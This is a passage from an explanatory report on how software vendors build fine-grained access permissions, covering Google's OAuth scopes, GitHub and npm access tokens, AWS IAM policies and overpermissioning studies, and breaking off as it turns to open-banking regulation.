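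Public embarrassment explains the timing of Google's restrictions better than market position does, since Gmail had been popular for years. In 2017 the mail service Unroll.me apologised after reports that it had sold data from users' emails to companies including Uber. In July 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* described how much access outside developers had to Gmail messages, and Google announced its restrictions three months later. Google's internal review had begun before the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, so that scandal cannot have been the original cause.

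Google's position probably let it pass the cost to developers, while the scandals increased its expected losses from doing nothing. Two companies are too few to separate these causes with confidence. Both platforms, though, became stricter mainly by restricting who had access or what they could collect, and did much less to let users choose finer limits.

### What users do with permission screens

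Most users pay little attention to the screens that describe an app's access, which may have weakened demand for those finer limits. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or not install the app. In 2012 Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) cites another study, from four years later, in which 13% opened it. These figures don't prove that users were indifferent, since ignoring a list that offers no choice may be sensible. In a separate survey of Android users cited by Balash and colleagues, 80% wanted to refuse at least one permission.

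In a 2021 study of Google accounts, Balash and colleagues surveyed 432 people and then invited some of them back, 214 of whom installed a browser extension that displayed the apps connected to their own accounts. Of these 214, 67% had at least one outside app connected, and 79% said they rarely or never reviewed their apps. After seeing the list, 95% wanted a reminder to review it at least once a year. The participants were younger than the general population and may have given answers they thought the researchers wanted, so true interest in reminders could be lower.

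Most participants were only slightly concerned about their apps' access, or not concerned at all. They worried more about apps seeing personal information such as their email address than about apps reading or changing their email, calendars or files. Some assumed that Google had vetted the apps. By then Google did review apps that requested restricted scopes, but someone reading the consent screen could easily overestimate what the review guaranteed.

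Smith had promised in 2018 that users would be able to approve each permission separately, for example by sharing a calendar but not Drive files. In September 2021 Balash and colleagues found that popular services including Dropbox and Zoom still required users to accept all the permissions or none. Approving permissions separately also does not make each one narrower. In 2026 Li and colleagues reported that users installing Zoom still had to let it both read and change their Google calendar.

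Coarse permissions may cost developers some users. In the study by Balash and colleagues, participants who wanted to change what an app could access were 5.8 times as likely to want to remove it altogether. Li and colleagues showed 100 people requests for broad and narrower access, and participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse the narrower ones. The effect is likely to be smaller in everyday use, because participants in an experiment probably read permission screens more carefully than people installing an app, and the researchers were testing their own system.

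Consumers put little direct pressure on Google because they seldom look at what they have granted. Consumer Gmail is also free, so Google cannot charge them more for finer control as it could a business. But if narrow requests persuade more people to connect an app, developers also have a reason to want finer scopes. Under the vendor's test, lost adoption is a reason against finer permissions, but for some apps finer permissions could increase adoption.

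### Requests for a single file or payment

An extension to OAuth lets an app describe the access it needs in much more detail than a scope allows. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, define a field called `authorization_details` for this purpose. An app that needed to read one spreadsheet could send a request like this invented one:

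```json
[
  {
    "type": "stored_file",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "budget-2026"
  }
]
```

The type field specifies what kind of resource the app is requesting, and the other two fields limit the request to particular actions and objects. The consent screen can then name the spreadsheet, and the server that holds it can refuse requests for any other file. The same format can describe a payment of €123.50 to a particular merchant.

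The values within one entry combine. If an entry lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as types of data, the app is requesting permission to read and write both contacts and photos. An app that needs only to read contacts and write photos must send two entries.

Interest in the extension has come largely from banking, where a customer may need to approve a specific payment. Google's developer instructions still describe access in terms of scopes, and Li and colleagues report that most OAuth providers offer only coarse access. They point out that a vendor adopting the extension has to change its API while keeping existing apps working, which can mean supporting the old method for a long time. The extension eases the change by letting an app use scopes and detailed requests together.

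App developers face extra work as well. RFC 9396 standardises the overall format of a request but lets each vendor decide which types exist and what they mean, much as Hardt's standard does with scopes. A server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, so a developer cannot count on the spreadsheet request working with another vendor. Developers cannot even compare two requests without knowing the particular API, because permission to write includes permission to read at some vendors but not at others.

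The extension also doesn't give apps a way to find out which requests a server accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a proposal by Zehavi (2026) of Raiffeisen Bank International, would have servers publish descriptions that apps can read automatically. When a request lacks necessary details, the server could also reply with the details the app should ask for. The proposal was still a draft in June 2026. An earlier proposal, *AuthZEN RAR Profile* (2024), would give the requests a stricter common format.

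Common formats would reduce the work for app developers, but the vendor would still have to enforce the permissions. To limit an app to flight confirmations, Google would have to decide which messages qualify and make Gmail apply that rule to every search, download and attachment.

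## GitHub's access tokens: the work of dividing an existing interface

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, divided access to an API that customers' scripts already relied on into dozens of narrower permissions. Google mostly avoided doing this with Gmail. GitHub launched the new permissions in October 2022, and in September 2026 they still did not allow everything the old ones did.

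GitHub keeps each software project in a repository, which holds the code, its history, bug reports (called issues), proposed changes and settings. Companies and open-source groups collect their repositories in organizations. Scripts often access a repository using a personal access token, which a user creates on GitHub's website and pastes into the script.

### What a classic token allows

Until 2022, GitHub offered only what it now calls classic tokens. The user gives a classic token one or more scopes, the most important of which is `repo`. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, this scope gives read and write access to code in public and private repositories, and control over who may collaborate on them. It also covers an organization's projects and team memberships. The user cannot restrict the scope to one repository, and the token does not have to expire.

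A coding agent that holds such a token to fix one bug can therefore change the code in every repository the token's owner can change. GitHub has narrower scopes for a few tasks, such as marking whether a version of the code passed its tests, but *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that no scope gives read-only access to source code. Even a security checker from the Open Source Security Foundation needs write access if it uses a classic token. The checker's documentation, *"Classic" Personal Access Token (PAT) Requirements and Risks*, warns that another maintainer of the project could use that token to impersonate its owner.

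GitHub's documentation describes personal access tokens as a replacement for passwords, which helps explain why the scope is so broad. A classic token starts with all of its owner's permissions, and scopes only remove some kinds of action. This design could still have included a read-only scope for code, so it only partly explains the breadth.

Customers had wanted narrower tokens for years. In *Limiting scope of a PAT to a single repository*, a thread on GitHub's support forum, one customer described a team that had given an outside build service the token of a shared "bot" account. A colleague with access to repository A but not repository B could edit the build instructions in A and use the bot's token to get into B. Separate bot accounts would have solved this, but they cost $9 each. GitHub's staff replied that finer scopes were "the biggest blip on the API team's radar" but promised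 no date. More than two years later, the feature was still in the "Future" section of GitHub's roadmap.

The extra accounts brought in some revenue, but that probably doesn't explain the delay, because staff recommended a free alternative, a GitHub App. This is a program registered with GitHub that can be given access to selected repositories, and it already used finer permissions. The customer switched to one, then found that it did not seem to work with GitHub's package storage.

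### The fine-grained token

The token GitHub launched in October 2022 had more than 50 permissions, most of which the user could set to no access, read, or read and write. A token could now give access to read issues but not code. The user also chose which repositories the token could reach, all of which had to belong to a single user or organization.

Fine-grained tokens also had to have an expiry date, which annoyed people who ran unattended scripts. In GitHub's feedback thread, *[Feedback tracking] Fine-grained personal access tokens*, one user argued that developers would find easy ways to reissue expired tokens, so the rule would add work without adding security. GitHub now allows tokens that never expire, though an organization can set a maximum lifetime.

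Before the launch, most organizations could neither see nor control the classic tokens that their members used on the organization's repositories. An organization owner must approve each fine-grained token unless the organization turns that rule off.

Requiring approval can make a narrow token harder to get than a broad one. A maintainer of virtualenv, a Python tool, wanted to automate its releases and created a token limited to the necessary repositories. An owner of the organization that hosts the project then had to approve it, as the maintainer explained in *Fine-Grained PAT Approvals and Release Automation in PyPA Projects*. The owners are volunteers, and one replied that they had seen the request but had no time. A classic token with access to all the maintainer's repositories would have needed no approval. Another participant suggested dropping the rule because it discouraged people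 from using the safer token.

### Two and a half years of beta testing

GitHub kept the new tokens in beta until March 2025. By then, according to GitHub's *Fine-grained Personal Access Tokens [GA]* (2025), millions of users had made tens of billions of API calls with them. But many organizations could not adopt them fully, because GitHub did not promise support for a beta feature and might change it in ways that broke their scripts. In the same announcement, GitHub acknowledged that more work was needed before the new tokens could "entirely replace" classic ones.

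| Can a fine-grained personal token be used for this? | October 2022 | March 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphQL, GitHub's second API | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several organizations at once | No | No | No |
| Repositories where the user is an outside collaborator | No | No | No |
| Contributing to public repositories where the user is not a member | No | No | No |
| Packages API, for stored software packages | No | No | No |
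| Checks API, for reporting test results | No | No | No |

The 2026 column comes from GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, which also lists a gap for projects owned by a user's own account. It omits two gaps that were in the March 2025 announcement: access to a company's internal repositories outside the chosen organization, and management of an enterprise account, which groups several organizations. GitHub has made progress on enterprise management mainly through GitHub Apps, which gained permission to manage enterprise teams in February 2026 (GitHub, 2026). A month later, GitHub's roadmap still listed broader enterprise permissions for apps as future work.

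Some of the remaining gaps probably follow from the new design. Each token belongs to one user or organization. A token that covered three organizations would need three approvals, and GitHub would have to decide what happens if one of them refused. The approval process also has no clear way to handle someone who contributes to an open-source project without being a member.

GitHub still issues classic tokens, but organizations have been able to block them since 2022. Guillaume Smet's *Restricting access with personal token classic on quarkusio org*, for example, asked members of the organization behind Quarkus, an open-source Java project, to switch from classic tokens before a ban planned for the end of April 2026. Blocking classic tokens leaves outside collaborators with no personal token that works on the organization's repositories, because they cannot use fine-grained tokens there.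 It can also stop other companies' products from working. In 2023 a user of GitKraken, a program for working with repositories, lost access to an employer's code after the employer blocked classic tokens, the only personal tokens GitKraken accepted. Others reported similar trouble in *Support Fine-Grained PATs for GitHub Enterprise*.

### Where the work went

GitHub's announcements give no budget for the project, but they show the kinds of work involved. RTI estimated that adding roles cost an average developer $550,000, which did not include dividing permissions like this.

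An API has many endpoints, each handling one kind of request, and GitHub had to decide which permission each endpoint requires. Often an endpoint accepts more than one permission. A program can list a project's collaborators if it has either write permission for the repository's projects or administrator permission for the organization's projects, according to GitHub (2023). GitHub also had to decide which actions a single permission should cover. One user in the feedback thread wanted a script to create repositories, but the necessary permission also allowed it to delete them, so the user gave up on automating the task.

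GitHub keeps adding permissions, partly because new products need their own, and its documentation listed 77 by July 2026. For example, when GitHub introduced tools for using AI models, it created a permission for them, and in May 2025 it began refusing fine-grained tokens that lacked it. Classic tokens continued to work unchanged (GitHub, 2025).

Old scripts make permissions harder to correct. Until 2023, a program with permission only to read and write packages could also create branches and tags, the named versions of a project's code. GitHub closed that loophole but had to notify the customers who relied on it and give them extra time, according to its *Changes to token permission on packages* (2023). Users with classic tokens had to add a scope that also lets a token change code in public repositories, so narrowing one permission led some of them to grant a broader one. In January 2026,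 GitHub moved access to one kind of data about software builds out of the general "contents" permission and into a separate one. Customers had three weeks to update their scripts, according to GitHub's *New fine-grained permission for artifact metadata is now generally available* (2026).

Users also need to find the right settings. One complained of having to choose "read-only" in more than 30 separate menus. Another lost half a day trying to download a private package before noticing that fine-grained tokens did not support this. In August 2025 GitHub introduced a searchable menu and links that fill in a token's settings. GitHub (2025) credited these changes to two people who had joined the team for the summer, so this part of the work was not very expensive.

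In 2023, GitHub added a line to the API's replies that lists the permissions an endpoint accepts. This helps explain an error only if the program making the request shows the line to its user. The following year, a developer reported a failed upload whose log contained almost nothing except the message "Resource not accessible by integration" (jsoref, 2024).

Finally, GitHub has to run two token systems. It maintains separate documentation and error information for each, and either can fail alone. For about an hour on 10 August 2026, a change to the website stopped users from creating fine-grained tokens but did not affect classic ones, according to GitHub's *Disruption with creation of fine grained personal access tokens* (2026). Developers of software that connects to GitHub also have to support both. Review Board, a tool for checking code changes, added fine-grained tokens only in May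 2026. Review Board's *Support GitHub fine-grained PATs* (2026) explains that its old test for whether a token was suitable relied on information that GitHub returns only for classic tokens, so its developers had to write another.

GitHub's new tokens reused the permissions it had already built for GitHub Apps, so a vendor with only coarse permissions would have more work to do. But the four years the project took may overstate its difficulty. GitHub may have assigned few engineers to it, since most customers could keep using classic tokens, and its announcements don't show whether the project took so long because it was hard or because it was a low priority.

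### How npm withdrew its classic tokens

GitHub moved much faster at npm, a registry it owns for packages of ready-made JavaScript code. GitHub says developers publish more than 30,000 packages there every day. Someone who steals a publishing token can add malicious code to a package, and the people who install the package suffer most of the harm.

In December 2022, GitHub introduced npm tokens that customers could limit to certain packages, to reading or writing, and to a period of time (*Limit scope of npm tokens with the new granular access tokens*). Classic tokens remained available for another three years. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through maintainers' accounts, stealing tokens and other secrets and inserting itself into popular packages. GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages.

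Within weeks GitHub announced that it would withdraw classic tokens. *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* also promoted trusted publishing, in which a build service proves its identity to npm for each release, so nobody has to store a publishing token. GitHub had introduced trusted publishing in July and intended to let its use grow "organically", but the attacks led GitHub to promote it actively.

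From 5 November, developers could no longer create classic tokens. GitHub planned to revoke the existing ones on 19 November but postponed this to finish a command-line tool for managing their replacements first. It revoked them on 9 December, as GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) confirms. New tokens that could publish packages lasted seven days by default and 90 at most.

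Many maintainers supported the withdrawal. Samuel Attard, a maintainer of the software framework Electron, wrote "This is good, get rid of them", though the wider plan meant moving more than 50 packages to a new publishing method. *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) collected objections that were mostly about the replacements. Trusted publishing worked only with the build services of GitHub and GitLab, so companies that used others would have to replace tokens by hand. That gave GitHub an advantage over some competitors, though GitLab, whose service was also supported, is a competitor too.

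Jordan Harband doubted that short lifetimes would have prevented any real attack, because attackers usually use a token soon after stealing it. Expiry does at least disable forgotten tokens. Eric Cornelissen warned that frequent renewal would lead developers to create one broad token instead of a separate token for each package. If he was right, short lifetimes would undo some of the benefit of letting developers limit a token to particular packages.

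More complaints followed the revocation. Developers who published from their own computers now had to sign in again every two hours, and after three days GitHub extended the limit to twelve. It also temporarily restored an old endpoint because removing it had caused problems for users of Yarn, another tool for installing packages. In the discussion thread run by GitHub (2025), one maintainer reported that an automated release process broke because npm had renamed one field in its list of tokens. CircleCI, which runs a build service, published instructions for customers whose jobs had begun to fail.

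The attack gave GitHub more reason to replace npm's classic tokens quickly, but they were also easier to replace than GitHub's own. People mainly use them to install and publish packages, and npm's finer-grained tokens had covered most of those uses since 2022. If GitHub revoked its own classic tokens now, many outside contributors would have no personal token that worked.

Finer tokens did not fully solve npm's problem, because an attacker with a token that can publish one popular package can infect everyone who installs it. In July 2026 GitHub stopped tokens that bypass two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) from changing a package's maintainers or creating more tokens. From about January 2027 these tokens will also no longer be able to publish directly, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). A program will still be able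 to use such a token to prepare a release, but a maintainer will have to approve it.

### Have coding agents made this cheaper?

No vendor appears to have published an account of adding finer permissions with AI help, so there is no direct measure of how much work AI saves. AI does write a lot of code, though. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

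Much of GitHub's list looks well suited to coding agents. An agent can go through hundreds of endpoints, propose a permission for each, add the check, write a test that tries to bypass it and draft the documentation. People still have to decide whether creating and deleting a repository should be one permission or two, and customers need time to change their scripts.

The invented vendor described earlier would build finer permissions only if the cost of building them fell from $3m to less than $1m. If agents cut the cost of writing and testing code by 90% and left everything else unchanged, writing and testing would have to make up about three-quarters of the original $3m for the total to fall below $1m. If they made up half, the total would fall only to $1.65m.

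GitHub's record gives some reason for doubt. It sells a coding assistant, Copilot, and coding agents improved enormously between March 2025 and September 2026, yet GitHub closed none of the gaps for outside collaborators, multiple organizations, Packages and Checks. If writing the code had been the main obstacle, it would probably have closed some of them. But GitHub may have had more profitable uses for its agents, in which case they reduce the work of adding finer permissions without making those permissions a higher priority.

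Agents could also help customers switch to new tokens, which would make it easier for vendors to withdraw the old ones. They were of limited use when npm withdrew its old tokens in December 2025. One maintainer whose publishing process had stopped working wrote that "even Claude" could not help, and another complained that instructions for the old tokens were still online. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, but they still need accurate instructions from the vendor.

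## Amazon's cloud permissions: fine control that customers struggle to use

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out servers, storage and other computing services, divides access far more finely than GitHub does. Its customers can allow or refuse about 18,300 actions across 437 services, according to the *AWS IAM Data Dashboard*, an undated third-party count. The service for renting servers has 673 actions. Customers can therefore limit a program very precisely, but many grant far more access than their programs need.

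### From a master key to thousands of actions

Before September 2010, the keys to an AWS account gave control of everything in it. Alestic's *Improving Security on EC2 With AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM)* (2010) describes a common problem with servers that backed up their own disks. Such a server needed to send commands to AWS, so its owner stored the account's keys on it. Anyone who broke into the server could then take over the whole account.

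That month AWS (2010) previewed its Identity and Access Management (IAM) service. A customer could now create a separate user for each employee or program, each with its own keys and permissions. The backup program's user could be allowed to make backups and nothing else. An early AWS post explained that new users had no permissions until the customer granted some.

The full release in May 2011 covered fifteen services. It already let customers limit access by action and object, and add conditions such as a date. AWS's *Happy 10th Birthday* lists what followed:

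- **Temporary credentials (2011 and 2012).** Employees could sign in with their company's existing accounts and receive AWS keys that soon expired. From June 2012, a program on a rented server could also get short-lived keys through a role, so nobody had to store permanent ones there.
- **Limits across an organization (2017).** Large customers often have many AWS accounts. They can now set limits that apply to a whole group of them. Such a limit grants nothing itself, but it can stop even an account's own administrator from, say, deleting security logs.
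- **Rules based on labels (2018).** A customer can label programs and data, then let programs labelled "payments" use only data with the same label. Administrators don't have to name each item.

IAM checks every command sent to AWS. It handled a couple of thousand checks a second in 2011 and 1.2 billion a second by June 2025, according to IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025). Customers' own rules have multiplied too. In May 2026, AWS raised the maximum number of roles in one account from 5,000 to 10,000 (AWS, 2026).

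### Why Amazon built it

Large customers were probably the main reason. In August 2011, AWS announced that employees could sign in with their company's own accounts, alongside Direct Connect, a private network line between a customer's offices and Amazon's data centres (InfoQ, 2011). A start-up with three engineers needs neither, but a bank could hardly move to AWS if its thousands of employees all had to share one set of keys.

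Audits gave such customers another reason to want separate users. A company subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would struggle to show who could change its financial data if ten engineers used the same key. Audits probably influenced AWS's decision, but this is an inference.

AWS also needed IAM for its own products. Many of its services work by calling other AWS services on the customer's behalf, and since 2017 they have been able to do this through special roles with defined permissions. This use began too late to explain why AWS launched IAM, but it gives AWS a reason to keep improving it.

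By the vendor's test, AWS had unusually good reasons to build fine permissions. It earns more when customers move more of their systems to its cloud, so it captures a large share of the value of making them comfortable doing so. It started when it had only fifteen services to cover, and could spread the cost of one shared checking system over the hundreds that came later. Developers who found fine permissions too much trouble could avoid them by typing an asterisk, so AWS lost few developers.

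### Reading a policy

Customers write IAM permissions as short documents called policies. This invented one would suit the retailer's monitoring program if the retailer kept its logs in S3, Amazon's file storage service:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-logs/payments/*",
      "Condition": {
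        "DateLessThan": {
          "aws:CurrentTime": "2027-01-01T00:00:00Z"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The "Version" line gives the edition of the policy language, not the date of the policy. "Effect" is set to allow access, whereas "Deny" would forbid it. "Action" lets the program read the contents of files in S3. "Resource" limits this to files in the payments folder of a storage area, or bucket, named shop-logs, and the asterisk stands for any file name. "Condition" ends the permission on 1 January 2027. The policy doesn't include the name of the monitoring program because the retailer attaches the policy to that program's role.

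Even with this careful policy, the program would stop with an error if it didn't know the log files' names and had to list them first. Listing is a separate action, `s3:ListBucket`, which the retailer must grant on the bucket rather than on the files inside it.

An administrator in a hurry can avoid such problems with a broader policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
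      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

| | Narrow policy | Wildcard policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the program can do | Read files | Everything S3 offers, including deleting files and making them public |
| Which files | Payment logs in one bucket | All files in all the account's buckets |
| For how long | Until 1 January 2027 | Until somebody changes the policy |

The asterisk in `s3:*` covers 106 actions, according to *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026). If AWS adds another action to S3, a program granted `s3:*` will receive that one too.

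Yeboah-Duako and Datta, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examined 789 open-source applications built on Lambda, an AWS service that runs small pieces of code called functions. In 114 of them (14%), they found policies that allowed all of a service's actions on all resources, as the one above does. Asterisks appeared in the resource line in 80% of applications and in the action line in 23%. An asterisk in the resource line can be dangerous even when the policy allows only one action. In the Capital One breach, according to the researchers, permission to read any bucket exposed more than 700 buckets.

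AWS also offers ready-made policies. One of the earliest gave full access to every service, as IT World Canada's *Amazon adds identity management to Web console* noted. Ready-made policies spare customers a lot of work, but they tend to be broad because they have to suit many customers, and AWS can change them. In December 2021, AWS accidentally gave its own support role permission to read the contents of customers' files, when it had meant to allow access only to descriptive information about them.

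### How much access goes unused

Yeboah-Duako and Datta estimate that the median Lambda application held nine permissions and needed one, and that 48% of the applications held more than they needed. Together, the applications held 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, but these totals exaggerate the excess in a typical application. Ten applications granted every action in AWS, and at about 18,300 actions each, they could account for a third of the permissions held.

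In 89% of the applications, all functions shared one policy. In one task-management program, five functions shared six permissions although each used only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Applications with a single shared policy had 96 times the permissions they needed, while those with a policy for each function had 3.6 times. Developers who write separate policies are probably more careful in other ways too, so the separate policies may not explain the whole difference.

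The researchers estimated which permissions each application needed by having software read its code, a method that can miss some. They chose public projects with at least ten "stars" from GitHub users, and some of those may be demonstrations that no company runs. But unlike the companies behind most other figures on unused access, the researchers had no product to sell.

Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that 99% of more than 680,000 users, roles and services in cloud accounts had excessive permissions. The company sells cloud security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The figure also doesn't show how many unneeded permissions each had, and a role with a single unneeded permission is a much smaller risk than one with thousands.

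Business applications show a similar pattern. Oso, which sells permission software, and the data security firm Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, about 1,500 each. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* reports that 96% went unused over 90 days. Much of this came from people who never opened the application, but even among workers who used it, 83% of permissions went unused. The companies sampled already invest in controlling access, so others may do worse.

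Sonrai Security, another vendor, looked only at sensitive permissions, such as those for destroying data. It found that 92% of the users and programs with these permissions did not use them over 90 days. Of those that did not use them, 87% were programs. The title of its article, *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, makes a different and unsupported claim.

Microsoft reported in 2023 that organizations used about 1% of the permissions they granted. In 2021, it had reported that over 90% of users and programs at more than 150 organizations used less than 5% of theirs. Such percentages depend heavily on how many permissions exist. An administrator who is allowed all 18,300 AWS actions and uses 183 of them has used 1%. If AWS split each action in two, the figure could fall to 0.5% without any change in what the administrator could do.

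Some unused permissions are still needed. A program that closes a company's books each December, or restores data after a fire, will look idle in most 90-day periods. The surveys leave little doubt that customers grant too many permissions, but they can't show how many of the unused ones a sensible administrator would remove.

Customers have also been slow to adopt AWS's other limits. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) sampled thousands of the monitoring company's customers. Of the AWS users with permanent access keys, 30% had a key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023, although AWS has offered temporary credentials since 2011. Nearly all the organizations (96%) grouped their accounts in the way that organization-wide limits require, but only 2.3% used the main kind of limit to keep data within trusted accounts and networks, up from 0.7% a year earlier. More of them (47%)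 set such rules on individual storage buckets. Build systems are moving away from permanent keys. Among organizations that connected GitHub's build service to AWS, 54% used only short-lived credentials, up from 37% in 2024.

### Why administrators grant too much

An administrator who grants too little access soon hears about it, because a program stops and somebody complains. Excess access breaks nothing, and Shen and colleagues note that it can go unnoticed for months, until an attacker uses it. The administrator who granted it may have changed jobs by then.

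This can even be rational for a typical customer. In the earlier invented example, finer permissions save the average customer $100 a year in losses. At RTI's hourly rate for finance staff, two hours of work lost to denied requests would cancel that saving. A bank with millions of customers' records has far more to lose, so it should tolerate many more interruptions.

*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al.) examined 486 cases from forums and mailing lists. In 38.1% of them, the fix granted too much access and created a security hole. People who ask for help online may have harder problems or less experience than other administrators, so the rate across all denied requests could well be lower.

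Many such fixes begin with an uninformative error message. In a case that Shen and colleagues describe, a user couldn't download a file from a server, and the log recorded only "Permission denied". The cause was a setting that blocked certain file names, but the administrator tried several other changes first, and some of them gave more people access to the server.

The same researchers then tested whether better messages would help. They built a tool that adds the missing details, such as which setting blocked the request, and gave 32 administrators six real problems to solve. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages, which also helped them find the cause 64% faster. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, describes a related experiment in which another tool reduced the share of insecure fixes from 44% to 2%.

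Better messages also need not take a vendor much work. In the five server programs that Shen and colleagues studied, the information missing from the message was usually already available in the code that refused the request, but developers had not included it.

These experiments used ordinary server software, but AWS customers face a harder version of the problem. *AWS Access Denied* (Gebala, 2026) lists seven kinds of rule that can block a request. If any one of them blocks a request, no permission granted elsewhere can override it. An administrator can therefore keep adding permissions to a role without effect because a limit on the whole organization is blocking the request. Error messages have identified the exact policy responsible only since January 2026, more than fourteen years after IAM's full release.

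Customers of other cloud vendors have similar difficulties. For *Mapping the Cloud* (2026), Hashmi, Kashif and colleagues collected about 251,900 questions and answers on cloud security from the programming forum Stack Overflow and read a sample of 625 closely. They found problems with signing in or controlling access in every type of cloud use they identified, and often traced them to documentation that was incomplete or too general for the task.

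### Tools that write and trim policies

AWS now has several ways to spare customers the work of writing policies. Since April 2021, customers have been able to run a program for a while and then have AWS draft a policy that permits only the actions the program used. This works well for a program that does the same thing every day, but the draft will omit permissions needed only for the December accounts unless the period includes December. The program also needs broad access while AWS observes it.

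Sonrai Security sells a product that blocks sensitive permissions nobody has used. If a program later needs one for a rare task, an employee can restore it by approving a request in a chat service. Sonrai reports that customers receive an average of six such requests every 90 days. If that is typical, the burden is light, but the figure comes from the seller and covers only companies that chose the product.

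Another AWS tool, IAM Access Analyzer, uses automated reasoning to check existing policies. It translates a policy into logic and works out whether any possible request of a certain kind, such as one from outside the customer's account, could succeed, whereas a normal test tries only particular requests. It can therefore prove that no outsider can read a bucket, but it cannot determine whether the monitoring program should be able to read it, because the policy contains no information about the program's purpose.

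An application's code contains more of that information. In November 2025 AWS released IAM Policy Autopilot, a free tool that reads the code, finds the AWS commands in it and drafts a policy to match (AWS, 2025). AI coding assistants such as Claude Code can run the tool, so they don't have to invent a policy themselves. It follows fixed rules and always drafts the same policy from the same code. In August 2026 AWS extended it to draft policies for setting up servers and storage as well as for running applications (AWS, *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, 2026).

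AWS staff said in a conference talk that the tool's policies had 97% fewer permissions than developers typically grant, according to a summary titled *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Reductions this large are easy to achieve when the original policies use wildcards. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's tool could remove 99% of the permissions in applications that used wildcards, but only 62% in those that didn't. Counting removed permissions also doesn't test whether the application still works afterwards, which is what administrators worry about most.

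Language models can also write policies directly. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which models wrote AWS policies from plain descriptions. These often differed from the correct policies and tended to allow too much, largely because the descriptions were vague. Models have improved greatly since then, but a vague description still doesn't specify exactly which permissions to grant.

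*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent measurements, though they cover policy languages other than IAM's. Its system searches an application's code, comments and documentation for hints about who should have access, and a language model then writes a policy. The hints can be widely scattered. According to one online bookstore's documentation, publishers could view their own books, but "own" was defined in a different file, and an exception in a code comment let a publisher named Dante see a book belonging to someone named William.

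They ran the system on 228 public projects. Depending on the language, 41% to 56% of the developer-written policies failed the language's own validity check. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the AI-written policies passed. Each AI-written policy took about five minutes to produce and test, and cost $0.55 to $1.57.

A valid policy can still make wrong decisions. To test for this, the researchers had different AI models read the same material and write sample requests with the expected answers. Policies in Cedar, a language AWS developed, gave the expected answer 82% to 86.5% of the time, compared with more than 98% for OpenFGA and 76% to 80% for Rego, two other policy languages. People who checked 390 of the sample requests judged 91.5% to 96.9% of the expected answers correct, so faulty tests explain only part of the disagreement. The true accuracy could also be lower, because the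 models that wrote the policies and those that wrote the tests might have misread the same comment in the same way.

Even a 5% error rate would be hard to accept unless somebody reviewed the policies. Users would notice wrong refusals as soon as they used the application, and the company would fix them, but wrong permissions would remain. A company that relied on complaints to correct its AI-written policies would therefore end up with overly permissive ones, much as it does with human administrators.

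All these tools suit ordinary programs better than AI agents. A backup program's code determines which commands it can send, but an agent chooses its commands as it works and may need different ones today than it did last month. The simplest solution is to give the agent broad access. The security vendor Tenable reports in its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) that at 18% of organizations, AWS's AI services could use roles with seriously excessive permissions. A customer could instead have a new policy written for each task, or restrict the agent through the software that runs it. Writing a policy costs around a dollar and takes around five minutes, which might be acceptable for long tasks, but a person who had to check each policy could easily spend more time on it than the agent saved.

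## Bank and health-record interfaces: permissions written by regulators

Google, GitHub and Amazon each invented their own permissions, so developers have to learn each company's set separately. In British banking and American health care, law led competing companies to adopt a common set. Lawmakers mainly wanted to let customers and patients take their data elsewhere, rather than to improve security. Banks and hospitals therefore needed new interfaces, and somebody had to decide what those interfaces would allow.

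### Handing over the bank password

Budgeting apps needed their users' transactions long before most banks offered an API, so they asked users for their online banking passwords. The app signed in as the user and extracted the figures from the pages a person would see, a practice developers call screen scraping.

Screen scraping had the drawbacks of password sharing that Hardt's OAuth standard lists, and at many banks an app with the customer's password could also move money. Scraping broke whenever a bank redesigned its pages. Banks also had trouble telling an authorised app from a thief, because both logged in with the correct password.

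Banks had little reason to build anything better. An interface would cost money, and many of its users would be firms hoping to win the banks' customers. A bank's share of the benefit was close to zero and might have been negative, so even a cheap interface could fail the vendor's test.

### The British order and the European directive

In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that big banks dominated retail banking and that more competition would help consumers and small businesses, according to Open Banking Limited, which runs the resulting standards. *The Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* (CMA, 2017) put the CMA's remedies into force and required the nine largest banks to agree on common standards for sharing data.

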